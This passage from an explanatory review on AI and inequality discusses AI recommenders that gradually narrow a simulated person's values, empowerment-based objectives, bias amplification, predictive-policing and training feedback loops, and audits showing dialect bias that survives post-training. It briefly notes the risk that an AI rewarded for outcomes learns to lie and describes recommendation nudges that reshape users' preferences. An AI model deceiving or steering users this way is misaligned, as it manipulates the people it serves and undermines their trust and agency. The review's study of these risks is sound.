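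When several people are involved, K is the sum of their scores. Mitelut and colleagues mention that developers could add a measure of inequality, and they note the similarity to John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst off. Their theory could therefore be extended to cover fairness between groups, but such fairness is not part of its core.

### Four options and a small nudge

They illustrate the danger with simulations of a person who repeatedly chooses between four actions. In the simplest simulation, the person chooses at random 10,000 times while an AI watches and estimates what each action is worth. The actions differ in their chances of success but have the same average reward.

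| Chance of success | Reward for success | Average reward | How often the AI ranked the action best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 23% |
| 25% | 4 | 1 | 28% |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 31% |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 18% |

The person has no reason to prefer any of the actions, but the AI ranks some best more often than others because it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward. If its estimate for the action that succeeds 1% of the time is near zero, one success raises it to about 10, far above the true average of 1. The estimate then takes 22 failures in a row to fall below 1 again. Estimates for the riskier actions vary more, so they spend more time at the top or bottom of the ranking.

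This AI only watches. The next simulation has no AI, and the value the person places on each action drifts at random to represent the influence of the wider world. The person keeps choosing all four actions about equally often.

Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI that recommends the action it estimates the person values most. Each recommendation also makes the person value that action slightly more, by 1/200 of the size of the random influences. Over 10,000 steps, the person largely stops choosing three of the four actions. Using only the person's starting values to make recommendations reduces this effect but doesn't prevent it. The person's choices stay more varied when a hard limit stops the AI from devaluing any option too far. Mitelut and colleagues call this result trivial, since the limit rules out the problem directly.

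A nudge this small can matter because random influences partly cancel out while the nudges add up. After 10,000 random pushes up or down, each of size 1, a value will typically have moved by about 100. If the AI also nudges the same action upwards by 1/200 every time, the nudges add up to 50. Once an action is ahead, the AI keeps recommending it, which keeps it ahead.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on Mitelut and colleagues' assumption that every nudge works and nothing pulls the person's values back. Real people get bored, listen to their friends and sometimes resent advice. If each value also moved 1% of the way back to its starting point at every step, the nudges could never add more than half of one random push. The random influences would typically leave the value about seven pushes from where it started, so the AI would hardly matter. The simulations show that a weak influence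 can take over when nothing counteracts it, but they are not evidence of how strongly real AI systems affect people.

One can also question whether the simulated person has lost agency, since the other three actions are still available and she has only stopped valuing them. A musician who gives up three hobbies to practise the violin narrows her life in the same way, and most people would call that a use of her agency. But the musician had a reason for her choice, whereas in the simulation all four actions were equally good and the person came to value only one because an AI kept recommending it.

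The paper concerns humans in general, and its simulated person belongs to no social group, so any application to marginalised groups is an inference. In the simulation, luck largely determines which action wins, so different people would end up favouring different actions. A model with a learned bias might instead nudge most girls towards the same few jobs. People with fewer other sources of advice might also have less to counteract the nudges. Both effects are plausible, but only measurements on real users could show how large they are.

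### Who decides which capabilities count

Anyone who wants AI to expand people's capabilities has to say which ones matter. London and Heidari use Nussbaum's list as their example, and Mitelut and colleagues suggest starting from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Both lists have broad support, but they are too general to settle most design decisions. A welfare office could defend a fraud-detection model because it protects the budget for people's health, while claimants could object that it reduces their control over their own lives.

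Scholars also disagree about the minimum level. London and Heidari let it vary with a person's characteristics, because someone with a profound disability may be unable to reach the usual level of control over her environment, for example. Nussbaum has argued that the minimum should be the same for everyone. Her position seems safer, because people have often underestimated what disabled people can do, and a lower minimum would excuse an institution from trying.

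Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to avoid a list altogether. They measure a person's power by how many possible goals she could achieve, whichever of them she actually has:

power = log₂ Σ C²

C is roughly the probability that she would achieve a goal if she pursued it, discounted for delay. The sum covers all her possible goals. Someone who can reliably achieve any one of 16 goals has a power of 4. A goal with a 50% chance of success counts a quarter as much as one she is certain to achieve. Because the AI never has to guess what she wants, low expectations can't mislead it the way they misled the careers chatbot.

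But the measure treats all goals alike. If the set of possible goals includes choosing between 16 ringtones, that choice counts as much as choosing between 16 careers. Someone also has to decide which goals go into the set. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the set from what language models have learned about human goals in general. Those models learned from text written in unequal societies, so they may overlook goals that matter mainly to people who wrote little of that text.

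### Helping people without overruling them

If deprived people sometimes ask for too little, it might seem right for an AI to decide for them. London and Heidari use a story about two friends on a subway platform to explain when this could be justified. One wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in conversation that she steps onto a downtown train. The other pulls her off. This is acceptable because he knows where she wants to go, she has missed a fact that would change her mind, he has no time to explain, and a tug on the arm is a minor intrusion compared with taking the wrong train.

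A chatbot will rarely meet all these conditions, because it can usually tell the user the fact she has missed. If a woman asked about cleaning jobs, it could mention the electrician's course and then help her with whichever she chose. Hiding the cleaning jobs for her own good would be unjustified paternalism. London and Heidari give the example of installing a monitoring device in the home of an older woman who values her privacy more than her safety, which would also be unjustified paternalism.

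Kazeev and Phan warn that if developers reward an AI for good outcomes, it may learn that lies can produce them. For example, patients follow a treatment better when they have too much confidence in it. Kazeev and Phan therefore make honesty a fixed constraint that no benefit can outweigh. This rule would be especially valuable for marginalised people, since institutions have often deceived them and said it was for their own good.

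Offering more options and accurate information avoids most of the paternalism, but a developer still has to choose which options an assistant mentions first, because no one can list them all.

### Measuring what people could have done

Capabilities are hard to measure because records show what people did, but not what else they could have done. Data on meals eaten would not distinguish Sen's fasting person from the starving one, and data on job applications would not show whether a woman avoided engineering jobs because she dislikes the work or because she expects to be rejected. Asking people helps, but the Bengal widows' answers and the research on the feeling of control suggest that self-reports can mislead.

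Formal measures avoid relying on self-reports, but they need a model of the world. To calculate a person's power, Heitzig and Potham's AI must predict how that person would behave if they had each possible goal, and what would happen next. It helps that these predictions can include social norms, because a norm that keeps women from travelling alone reduces their power. But if the AI has little data about a group, it may misjudge what members of that group can do. Mitelut and colleagues accept that calculating everyone's future agency may be computationally intractable.

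### One person's agency against another's

Even an accurate measure would leave conflicts between people. A manager's AI assistant might keep booking the best meeting rooms, leaving the rest of the team nowhere to meet. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce simulations in which an AI unintentionally harms a bystander.

Yang and colleagues simulated a grid with walls and movable boxes, where a user and a bystander each try to reach target squares and an assistant moves the boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, which they define as how much information a person's actions carry about what happens several steps later. If the same thing will happen whatever the person does, their empowerment is zero. The researchers then compared the bystander's empowerment under the trained assistant with that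 under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

Depending on the set-up, the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment in 27% to 96% of the grids. These percentages don't measure how much empowerment she lost, and people have more ways to respond than the simulated bystander, who never adapted to the assistant. But the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even on the same grids, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm, so the conflict results at least partly from how the assistant is designed.

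Heitzig and Potham's proposal is to put everyone's power into the objective and give more weight to people who have little. In its simplest form, with a landlord and a tenant, their formula for combined power is

combined power = −log₂(2^(−landlord's power) + 2^(−tenant's power))

Suppose the landlord can reliably achieve 16 goals and the tenant only two, and an AI can double the number for one of them.

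| | Landlord's power | Tenant's power | Combined power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Landlord's goals double | 5 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Tenant's goals double | 4 | 2 | 1.68 |

The AI would help the tenant. The combined power could never rise above 1 while the tenant had only two goals, however many more the landlord gained. Supporters of equal treatment could accept this more easily than a preference for particular groups, because the extra weight depends on a person's options, not her race or sex. But a landlord paying for an assistant probably won't choose one that puts his tenant first, so someone else would have to require it.

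## Do models copy the inequality in their data or enlarge it?

People who hold any of the four views can agree that models pick up inequality from their data, but it matters to all of them whether models also add to it. A model that only copies its records leaves a society about as unequal as before, but if a model enlarges a small gap each time its developers retrain it, the gap could eventually become large.

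A language model that predicts its training text well learns the proportions in that text, as in the nurse example. Bias amplification often happens later, when a program turns the model's probabilities into an answer.

### How accuracy rewards exaggeration

Suppose 70% of the cooking photographs in a training set show women. A program has to label the cook as a man or a woman in a new photograph that shows only a pan and a pair of gloved hands. If the picture gives no clue to the cook's gender, the label "woman" has a 70% chance of being right. A program that chose "woman" at random for 70% of such pictures would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The program is therefore most accurate if it answers "woman" every time, which turns 70% in the data into 100% in the output for these pictures.

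Most photographs give the program some evidence of the cook's gender. If it can recognise the cook's gender in half the pictures and has to guess in the other half, it labels 85% of the cooks as women. The excess shrinks as the evidence improves, and would disappear if the program made no mistakes.

Chatbots usually choose words at random according to the model's probabilities, which avoids the problem in principle. But developers can first adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, T:

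adjusted probability of word i = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change. At 0.5, the formula squares each probability and divides it by the sum of the squares. The squares of 0.7 and 0.3 are 0.49 and 0.09, so "woman" rises from 70% to 0.49/0.58, or about 84%.

| Temperature | How often the model makes the cook a woman |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
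| 0.7 | 77% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 60% |

Developers use low temperatures to make answers more consistent. High temperatures reduce the imbalance but also make all other unlikely words more likely, including wrong ones.

### Amplification in image labels

The classic measurement comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which studied software that labelled the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training photographs but only 16% in the software's labels for new ones. Men's share of the people serving food or drink fell from 40% to 12%. For "tuning", which was 88% male in the training photographs, the software labelled everyone a man.

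Across 212 activities, the link between an activity and the sex more common in the data for it grew by an average of 5 percentage points. The average increase was 7 points for activities in which one sex had made up more than 70% of the people. But only 46% of the activities showed any amplification.

Zhao and colleagues then made the software adjust its labels as a batch, aiming to keep each activity's share of men within 5 percentage points of the share in the training photographs. This cut the average amplification by about 40% with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, men's share rose only from 16% to 20%. The target was 33%, the share in the training photographs, so reaching it would still have reproduced the original imbalance.

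In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) investigated which conditions make amplification more or less likely. To control the bias fully, they created artificial groups. They sorted pictures of clothes, animals and objects into two classes and turned some into negatives. Being a negative stood in for membership of a social group, and the researchers set how strongly it was associated with each class.

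The models consistently amplified bias when group partly predicted class. They did not amplify it when the two were unrelated, because there was no bias to amplify, or when group determined class completely, because the bias was already at its maximum.

The most useful result is that amplification depends on how easy the group is to see compared with the class. The researchers superimposed pairs of photographs, such as an aeroplane and a bird, with one picture standing for the class and the other for the group. Models dampened the bias when the group picture was fainter and amplified it when the group picture was much clearer. Consistent with this, models relied on the easier clue early in training and made more use of the harder one as training continued.

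Medium-sized models amplified the inequality in their data less than very small or very large ones, and beyond a certain point, more training data also reduced amplification. Developers can therefore reduce it through ordinary tuning, though the setting that minimised amplification differed slightly from the one that gave the best accuracy.

These were simple two-way choices about pictures, so the results may not carry over to hiring or lending. If they do, the problem seems likely to be serious in hiring, because a first name usually reveals an applicant's sex, while a model has to work out her ability from several pages of evidence.

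### When the record is already wrong

Both of these studies compared a model with its data, but researchers can also compare the model or the data with the world. Suppose women are 60% of real cooks, 70% of the cooks in online photographs and 84% of the cooks in stories by a chatbot trained on those photographs. The chatbot has amplified the imbalance in its data, but the photographs had already exaggerated the imbalance in the world, so even a chatbot that copied them perfectly would overstate the share of cooks who are women.

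In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found an exaggeration of this kind. They studied age because stereotypes about it, unlike most stereotypes, can be checked against a true value. US census figures show no systematic difference in age between women and men at work. Yet in about 1.4 million pictures and videos from Google and sites such as YouTube, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, women were younger than men on average.

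About half of these images came from Google searches for 3,495 kinds of people, from doctors to neighbours, and paid coders judged the age of each face. For celebrities, the researchers could use dates of birth instead. Women in IMDb's pictures were 6.5 years younger than men on average, though this may accurately reflect who the film industry employs.

The comparison with real ages is coarse because the census doesn't publish age by sex for single occupations. The researchers therefore matched 867 occupations to five broad industries and compared ages by industry. In services and production, women were older than men in every census year studied, but younger than men in Google's images.

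They also examined nine language models, ranging from word embeddings of the early 2010s to GPT-4. They measured how closely each model associated each kind of person with men or women, and with youth or age. In GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, the two associations had a correlation of 0.87, so the kinds of people it associated more with men also tended to be those it associated more with age. The other eight models showed similar patterns. This is good evidence that the models contain the stereotype, but not that they strengthened it, because the study didn't measure the same association in their training text.

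Pictures can also change what people believe. In an experiment with 459 Americans, one group searched Google for pictures of various occupations, uploaded one picture for each, and estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group searched for things such as apples and guitars before making the same estimates. People who had uploaded a picture of a woman estimated an average age 5.5 years lower than people who had uploaded a picture of a man for the same occupation.

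That figure overstates the effect of the pictures, because participants chose which picture to upload. People in the control group, who had seen no pictures of workers, already gave ages about 2.2 years lower for jobs they thought women usually did. Searching for pictures widened this gap by 0.8 years, which is a better estimate of what the search engine added.

The last test, in June 2024, used GPT-4o mini, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Guilbeault and colleagues asked it to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, giving it a woman's name for half and a man's for the rest. The women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. The model then scored the résumés out of 100. It gave higher scores to older applicants, and age raised men's scores more than women's.

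The difference in scores was small. Each extra year added about 0.04 points more to a man's score than to a woman's, or about 1.2 points more over 30 years. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men. The model was also scoring résumés it had written itself, so the test doesn't show how it would treat two real people with equal experience, though it shows how a woman who asks a chatbot to draft her résumé might end up with a less impressive one.

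### New biases from trial and error

A model can also develop a bias that was not in its training data. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. The player advises the mayor of an imaginary city on filling jobs. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). The player picks an applicant and learns whether the hire succeeded, aiming for as many successes as possible. In fact, every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

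The jobs belong to four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. To measure how far a player separated the groups, the researchers used

stratification = 2 − average over groups of (−Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the share of a group's jobs that belong to type j. If every group's jobs are spread evenly over the four types, the result is 0. If each group gets only one type of job, it is 2.

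| Who chose | Average stratification |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human players | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

(Random assignment scores above 0 because a group with about ten jobs rarely gets an even mix.)

Simple arithmetic may explain this. Each type of job comes up ten times. If a player keeps choosing the same group for a type of job until a hire fails, and each hire has a 90% chance of success, the first group chosen has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of getting all ten jobs. So if a Tufa does well as a doctor in the first round, the player may never hire a Weki as a doctor.

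Different groups got the good jobs in different runs, so the bias mostly didn't come from the invented names. Claude Sonnet 4's direct answers varied much less from run to run than the others, so the names or the order of the applicants may explain part of its high score.

The models' choices didn't conflict with their instructions, which were to maximise successful hires. With four equally good groups, who gets which job doesn't affect the total. But the models did no better in another version of the game where it did, because each group was best at one type of job, with success rates from 75% to 90%. Afterwards, two of the models named the best group for a job only 26% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Doubling the number of rounds didn't help.

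Newer and larger models separated the groups more than older and smaller ones did, although they usually do better on standard bias tests. Claude Sonnet 4's score for separation was more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku's. All the models in the study have since been replaced, so this trend may not have continued.

Wu and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect. Raising the temperature made little difference. Information about applicants' age and education helped more than their hair colour or tattoos, which is encouraging because real employers have plenty of relevant information. Adding diversity to the goal helped by far the most. Every model except Gemini then spread the groups more evenly than random assignment would.

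People who want models to treat individuals alike may dislike that remedy, since it rewards a model for taking group membership into account. It can also reduce the number of successful hires if groups really differ, for example in education. An employer could instead require a model to try a range of applicants before drawing conclusions about anyone.

### Two districts with equal crime

In the hiring game, a model's choices determined what it could learn next. The same is true of predictive policing software, which learns from the records of patrols it helped to direct. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) shows mathematically why such a system can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

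Suppose two districts, A and B, have the same amount of crime. Because of past policing, or by chance, the records contain 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. Police find ten crimes a week in whichever district they patrol. If the software sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, A's total reaches 160 after ten weeks and B's stays at 40. A's share of recorded crime has risen from 60% to 80%, so the software's forecast seems to have been right. Nobody is patrolling B, so nothing in the records can correct the forecast.

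The city could instead divide its patrols in proportion to the records. Officers would then find six crimes a week in A and four in B, so A's share would stay at about 60% and the error would persist but not grow. The two patrol policies differ in the same way as labelling every unclear picture "woman" differs from doing so 70% of the time.

Residents also report crimes, whether or not a patrol is nearby. Suppose they report five a week in each district.

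| Where patrols go | Reports from residents | A's share of recorded crime in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| All to the district with more records | None | Approaches 100% |
| All to the district with more records | Five a week in each district | 75% |
| In proportion to the records | None | Stays at about 60% |
| In proportion to the records | Five a week in each district | 50% |

Residents' reports appear to fix the problem completely in the last row only because the two districts have equal crime. If A had 60% of the crime, a week of patrols in A might find 12 crimes and a week in B eight, while residents might report six and four. Proportional patrols would then push A's share of the records to about 69%, and without any reports it would approach 100%. Ensign and Friedler likewise found that residents' reports weaken the loop but can't fully remove it.

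They also showed that changing what goes into the software can prevent the loop. For example, a city could count the crimes found per hour of patrol instead of the total number found. In the example with equal crime, the two districts would then look the same, as long as some officers still went to B.

How much this matters in a real city depends on the type of crime. Victims report most burglaries, but police usually learn about drug possession by searching people, so records of drug crime depend much more on where officers go.

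### When models learn from models

AI developers face a similar loop because the web they collect training data from now contains a lot of AI output. People also use models to label data, and those labels can be stereotyped. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) mentions that Google researchers once marked their translation system's output so they could avoid training on it later.

They worked out how far such a loop can go. Suppose that each round adds m new examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model, and that a model's bias never differs from the bias in its own training data by more than δ. Then, however many rounds there are,

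total drift from the original human data ≤ (m + k)/m × δ

If δ is 2 percentage points and people label half of the new examples, bias can drift by at most 4 points. If people label only a tenth of them, the limit is 20 points. With no new human examples, there is no limit. The result is reassuring if δ is small, because it means that a loop needn't keep increasing bias. But a program that always picks the most likely label can have a large δ, as the cooking example showed. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, generated text became more toxic and repetitive over the rounds, but much less so with random sampling than with a method that searched for the most likely text.

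The formula assumes that people keep labelling as they always have. The experiment with Google's pictures gives some reason to doubt this, because people who had searched for images of workers gave more stereotyped answers. If people's writing and labels drift towards what they see online, new human data will limit a model's drift less than the formula predicts. The formula also measures only drift from the original human data, not how biased those data were.

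### Fairness collapse

Models that learn mostly from other models' output can also lose quality and variety, which researchers call model collapse. Rare things disappear first. If a word makes up one in 1,000 words of a model's training text, and the model writes 1,000 words for its successor, there is a 37% chance that the word won't appear, in which case the successor can't learn it.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin reported in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (August 2026) that bias can increase in the same process. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies and trained it on those, repeating this for five rounds. In the "seeded" version, the model continued the opening words of real biographies, writing about half of the text. In the "few-shot" version,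 it saw three real biographies as examples and wrote a complete new one.

After each round, the researchers showed the model real biographies it hadn't trained on and asked it to choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they took the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies. They squared these differences, averaged them and took the square root to get an overall equal-opportunity gap. They also gave the model MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

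| Further rounds | Gap: human text only | Gap: seeded | Gap: few-shot | MMLU: human text only | MMLU: seeded | MMLU: few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 38.2 | 39.5 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 36.3 | 35.5 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 33.8 | 26.9 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 | – | 32.1 | 24.6 |

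With seeded text, the gap rose from 13.2 points to 19.4. For example, the model recognised male nurses less often than female nurses, by 9 points at the start and by 43 points after five rounds. With few-shot text, the gap rose to 18.8 points and then fell almost back to where it began. By then the model's MMLU score was no better than guessing, and it was also worse at recognising professions. Part of the fall may reflect this decline, because a model that guessed every answer would treat men and women alike.

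Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before quality falls, so a developer who watches only the usual quality measures will miss it. The first seeded round fits this claim, since the gap grew by nearly 3 points while the MMLU score barely moved. But over the next two rounds the gap hardly changed while the score fell by more than 6 points, and the largest increase in bias came after that.

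A further experiment supports their claim better. The researchers started each round from an early version of the model, so only the text carried over. After five rounds, the gap was 17.9 with seeded text and 18.9 with few-shot text, while the MMLU score had fallen by only 3 to 5 points.

Repeated training on real biographies written by humans lowered the MMLU score almost as much as training on seeded text did, so most of that loss seems to come from training only on biographies. But the gap stayed between 11 and 13 throughout, which makes it more likely that the extra bias came from the model's own writing than from repeated training in general.

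Other evidence in the paper is weaker. The model got better at predicting text as its bias grew, but the paper tested this on each round's own training text, and a model's own writing may just be easier to predict. The results also have no error margins, and for some professions they vary widely between rounds. For physicians, the gap between men and women went from 5 points to 44 and then to 12 in three consecutive seeded rounds.

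The experiment was also harsher than normal practice. Its model was tiny compared with those behind today's chatbots, and the researchers discarded each round's text before the next, whereas developers usually add new text to old and filter out some of the worst. Several studies of model collapse have found that enough human text prevents or limits it, which fits the formula above. Fairness collapse is therefore a plausible risk for a developer who trains heavily on unfiltered AI text, but nobody has shown it in a leading model.

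### Languages with little text

Even if there is enough human text in English, there may not be enough in Albanian or Swahili. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, argue that model collapse would reach such "low-resource" languages first. Their words and expressions are already rare in multilingual models' training data, so a model would lose them early. Collecting more human text is expensive. By one estimate they cite, paying fairly for a large model's training text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training itself.

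They also expect AI text to make up a larger share of what is online in these languages. How much people have written online depends largely on wealth and internet access, but almost anyone with a phone can now generate text. Suppose two languages have the same number of speakers, and people have written 100 million web pages in one and 1 million in the other. If the speakers of each language then generate a million pages with chatbots, AI will have written about 1% of the pages in the first language and 50% in the second. If pages arrived in those proportions, the limit on drift under Taori and Hashimoto's formula would be about twice as high in the second language.

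The evidence so far is thin. Jarvis and colleagues added generated sentences to real ones in several languages and measured how predictable the mixture was to GPT-2. By this measure, the languages became more alike, and Swedish and Polish changed most. But GPT-2 is an old model trained mainly on English, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

They also discuss reasons for doubt. People tell a chatbot which language to use, so it won't simply drift into English. Some researchers think that talk of collapse is exaggerated, and one paper suggests that developers could train trillions of models before anyone noticed a collapse. Jarvis and colleagues reply that this assumes plenty of human-written text, which many languages don't have.

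Filtering out AI text might help, but a filter can remove the wrong text. One widely used collection of web text excluded every page that contained any of about 400 offensive words, including pages by people who had reclaimed some of those words. A program that detects AI writing could similarly misclassify an unusual dialect as machine errors.

Speakers of a small language may therefore make later models worse at it by publishing AI-generated text. But if they don't publish any, their language will make up an ever smaller part of the web, and developers will have even less of it to train on.

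## Has later training removed the bias or only hidden it?

Before releasing a language model, developers usually post-train it, partly to stop it from repeating the insults and stereotypes it learned from the web during pretraining. This makes chatbots more polite about social groups, but it may not change how they assess a job application.

In a common form of post-training, people choose the better of two answers, and a program adjusts the model's parameters to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Suppose a pretrained model gives the word "lazy" a 4% probability (an invented figure) both when asked to describe Black people and when shown a message in African-American English and asked what the writer is like. People who test a chatbot for racism will ask about Black people and mark down the bad answers, but few will think to try the message. After training, the probability of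 "lazy" may be close to zero in descriptions of Black people but still 4% for the writer of the message. The correction could spread if the model processes the two requests in similar ways, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

Psychologists similarly distinguish people's explicit bias, which shows in the opinions they state about a group, from their implicit bias, which shows in associations and choices that don't seem to be about the group.

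### Passing the obvious tests

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, found a split of this kind in 12 models that are now old. They collected tweets in African-American English and versions with the same meaning in standard English. Without mentioning race, they put each tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with "intelligent", "lazy" or another adjective. For comparison, they asked the models openly about African Americans. They then averaged the favourability ratings, from −2 to 2, of the adjectives each model preferred.

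| | GPT-3 (no human feedback) | GPT-3.5 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked openly about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shown text in African-American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

GPT-3.5 did far better than GPT-3 on the open questions and about the same on dialect. OpenAI changed more than the feedback between the two models, so this comparison can't isolate the feedback's effect. Hofmann and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that companies filter open racism out of training data and penalise it in feedback because people know it exists, whereas few people recognise prejudice against a dialect.

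They also asked models to judge a defendant when the only evidence was a tweet. GPT-4 chose to convict in 50% of cases when the tweet was in African-American English and in 35% when it was in standard English. No court would try someone on this evidence alone, so the figures are evidence that the model associates the dialect with guilt, but they don't predict real verdicts.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested eight models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on the usual tests. For example, when a question didn't give enough information to choose between two people, it correctly declined to choose 98% of the time.

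The researchers then adapted a psychological test in which the model has to write one of two labels next to each word in a list. In one run, the labels were "boy" and "girl" and the words were 14 school subjects. GPT-4 put "girl" next to five arts subjects and two sciences, and "boy" next to five sciences and two arts subjects. The bias score is

share of "girl" subjects that are arts + share of "boy" subjects that are sciences − 1

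The score in this run was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. An even mix would score 0 and complete separation would score 1. In another run, GPT-4 scored 1 when given the labels "black" and "white" and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words.

The eight models as a group showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. But the most striking results may partly reflect the associations of the colour words, since English has long used "black" for gloom and "white" for purity. The bias was smaller when the researchers used African or Arab names instead, and they found none for Asian or Hispanic names.

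The researchers also gave the models decisions to make. In one task, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then recommended which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Julia the wedding workshop. It also tended to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary's job and a White candidate for an executive's. Higher scores on the word test were correlated with more biased decisions, but GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, so its word lists may have influenced its decisions. Its decisions were less biased when it considered one person at a time.

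Hofmann and colleagues describe human feedback as teaching models to conceal their racism. That goes beyond the evidence, because a model can respond well to questions about race and badly to word lists without the good answers concealing anything. Either way, the danger is that a developer who runs only the obvious tests will think the problem is solved. Deleting every stereotyped association would also be unwise because, as Bai and colleagues point out, a model with no information about stereotypes couldn't help anyone detect them.

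### Applications that differ only in a name

Auditors have also repeated the Emily and Lakisha experiment on language models, in tests called paired audits. The results matter to employers who already use such software and to the applicants suing Workday, one of its makers.

For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran an audit of this kind using about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. They wrote four pairs of applications for each advertisement, and in each pair one application had a typically White name and the other a typically Black name. They submitted the resulting 24,024 pairs to 14 models, one application at a time, and the models answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

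Across 24,024 pairs of applicants, the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes for only the White applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black applicant in 443. It gave both applicants the same answer in the rest. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points that a field experiment found at large American employers.

None of the 13 later models clearly favoured White names. Four showed no clear difference, and nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results could be due to chance, given how many models the study tested. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear difference by race or sex.

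Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected, reversing the bias instead of removing it, and that developers then got closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but they didn't run the obvious test, which is to compare the same model before and after post-training. A bias in either direction breaks the rule that a model should treat individuals alike.

Their evidence from before the reversal comes from a single model. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Alex Tamkin and colleagues that had already found a preference for women and minorities. An older audit of 11 models, described by Knowledge at Wharton, also found slightly higher ratings for women and minorities than for White men, and rewording the instructions didn't change this. The reversal may therefore have happened earlier at some companies than at others, rather than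 between 2023 and 2024 at all of them.

Gao and colleagues also made the models answer in one word and switched off their reasoning where possible. A model that reasons before it answers may behave differently. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on in two newer models, a small advantage for Black names shrank from 0.075 to 0.009 points on a five-point scale.

### The same content in another dialect

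If developers have mainly corrected the biases that auditors test for, a less obvious sign of race should produce a different result from an obvious one, such as a name. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, compared names with dialect as signs of race, using about 4 million judgements from 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

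In the names experiment, the models read short introductions by people who revealed almost nothing about themselves except a name. One said that they enjoyed quiet moments at home and that routine suited them. The models then answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was hireable. The dialect experiment used some of the same introductions without names, in either standard or African-American English. The table gives the average change in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points.

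| Question | Black name instead of a White name | African-American English instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person hireable? | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Is the tone professional? | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| Is this an educated speaker? | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Is the person self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |

All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, although the gap wasn't statistically significant in any single model. Arab names had a larger advantage (7.6 points), Asian names had an advantage of about 3 points, and Hispanic names had none.

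Other judgements about names followed familiar stereotypes. Most models rated people with Asian names as more intelligent but less likely to be leaders, and people with Hispanic names as more likely to be poor. Most models also rated all four minority groups as less self-disciplined than White people. These gaps were mostly a few points or less.

Dialect had much larger effects. Every model rated writers of African-American English as less hireable, and in 14 models the gap was statistically significant. Llama 4 Maverick never guessed that a writer of standard English had been to prison, but it guessed this 22% of the time when the same introduction was in African-American English.

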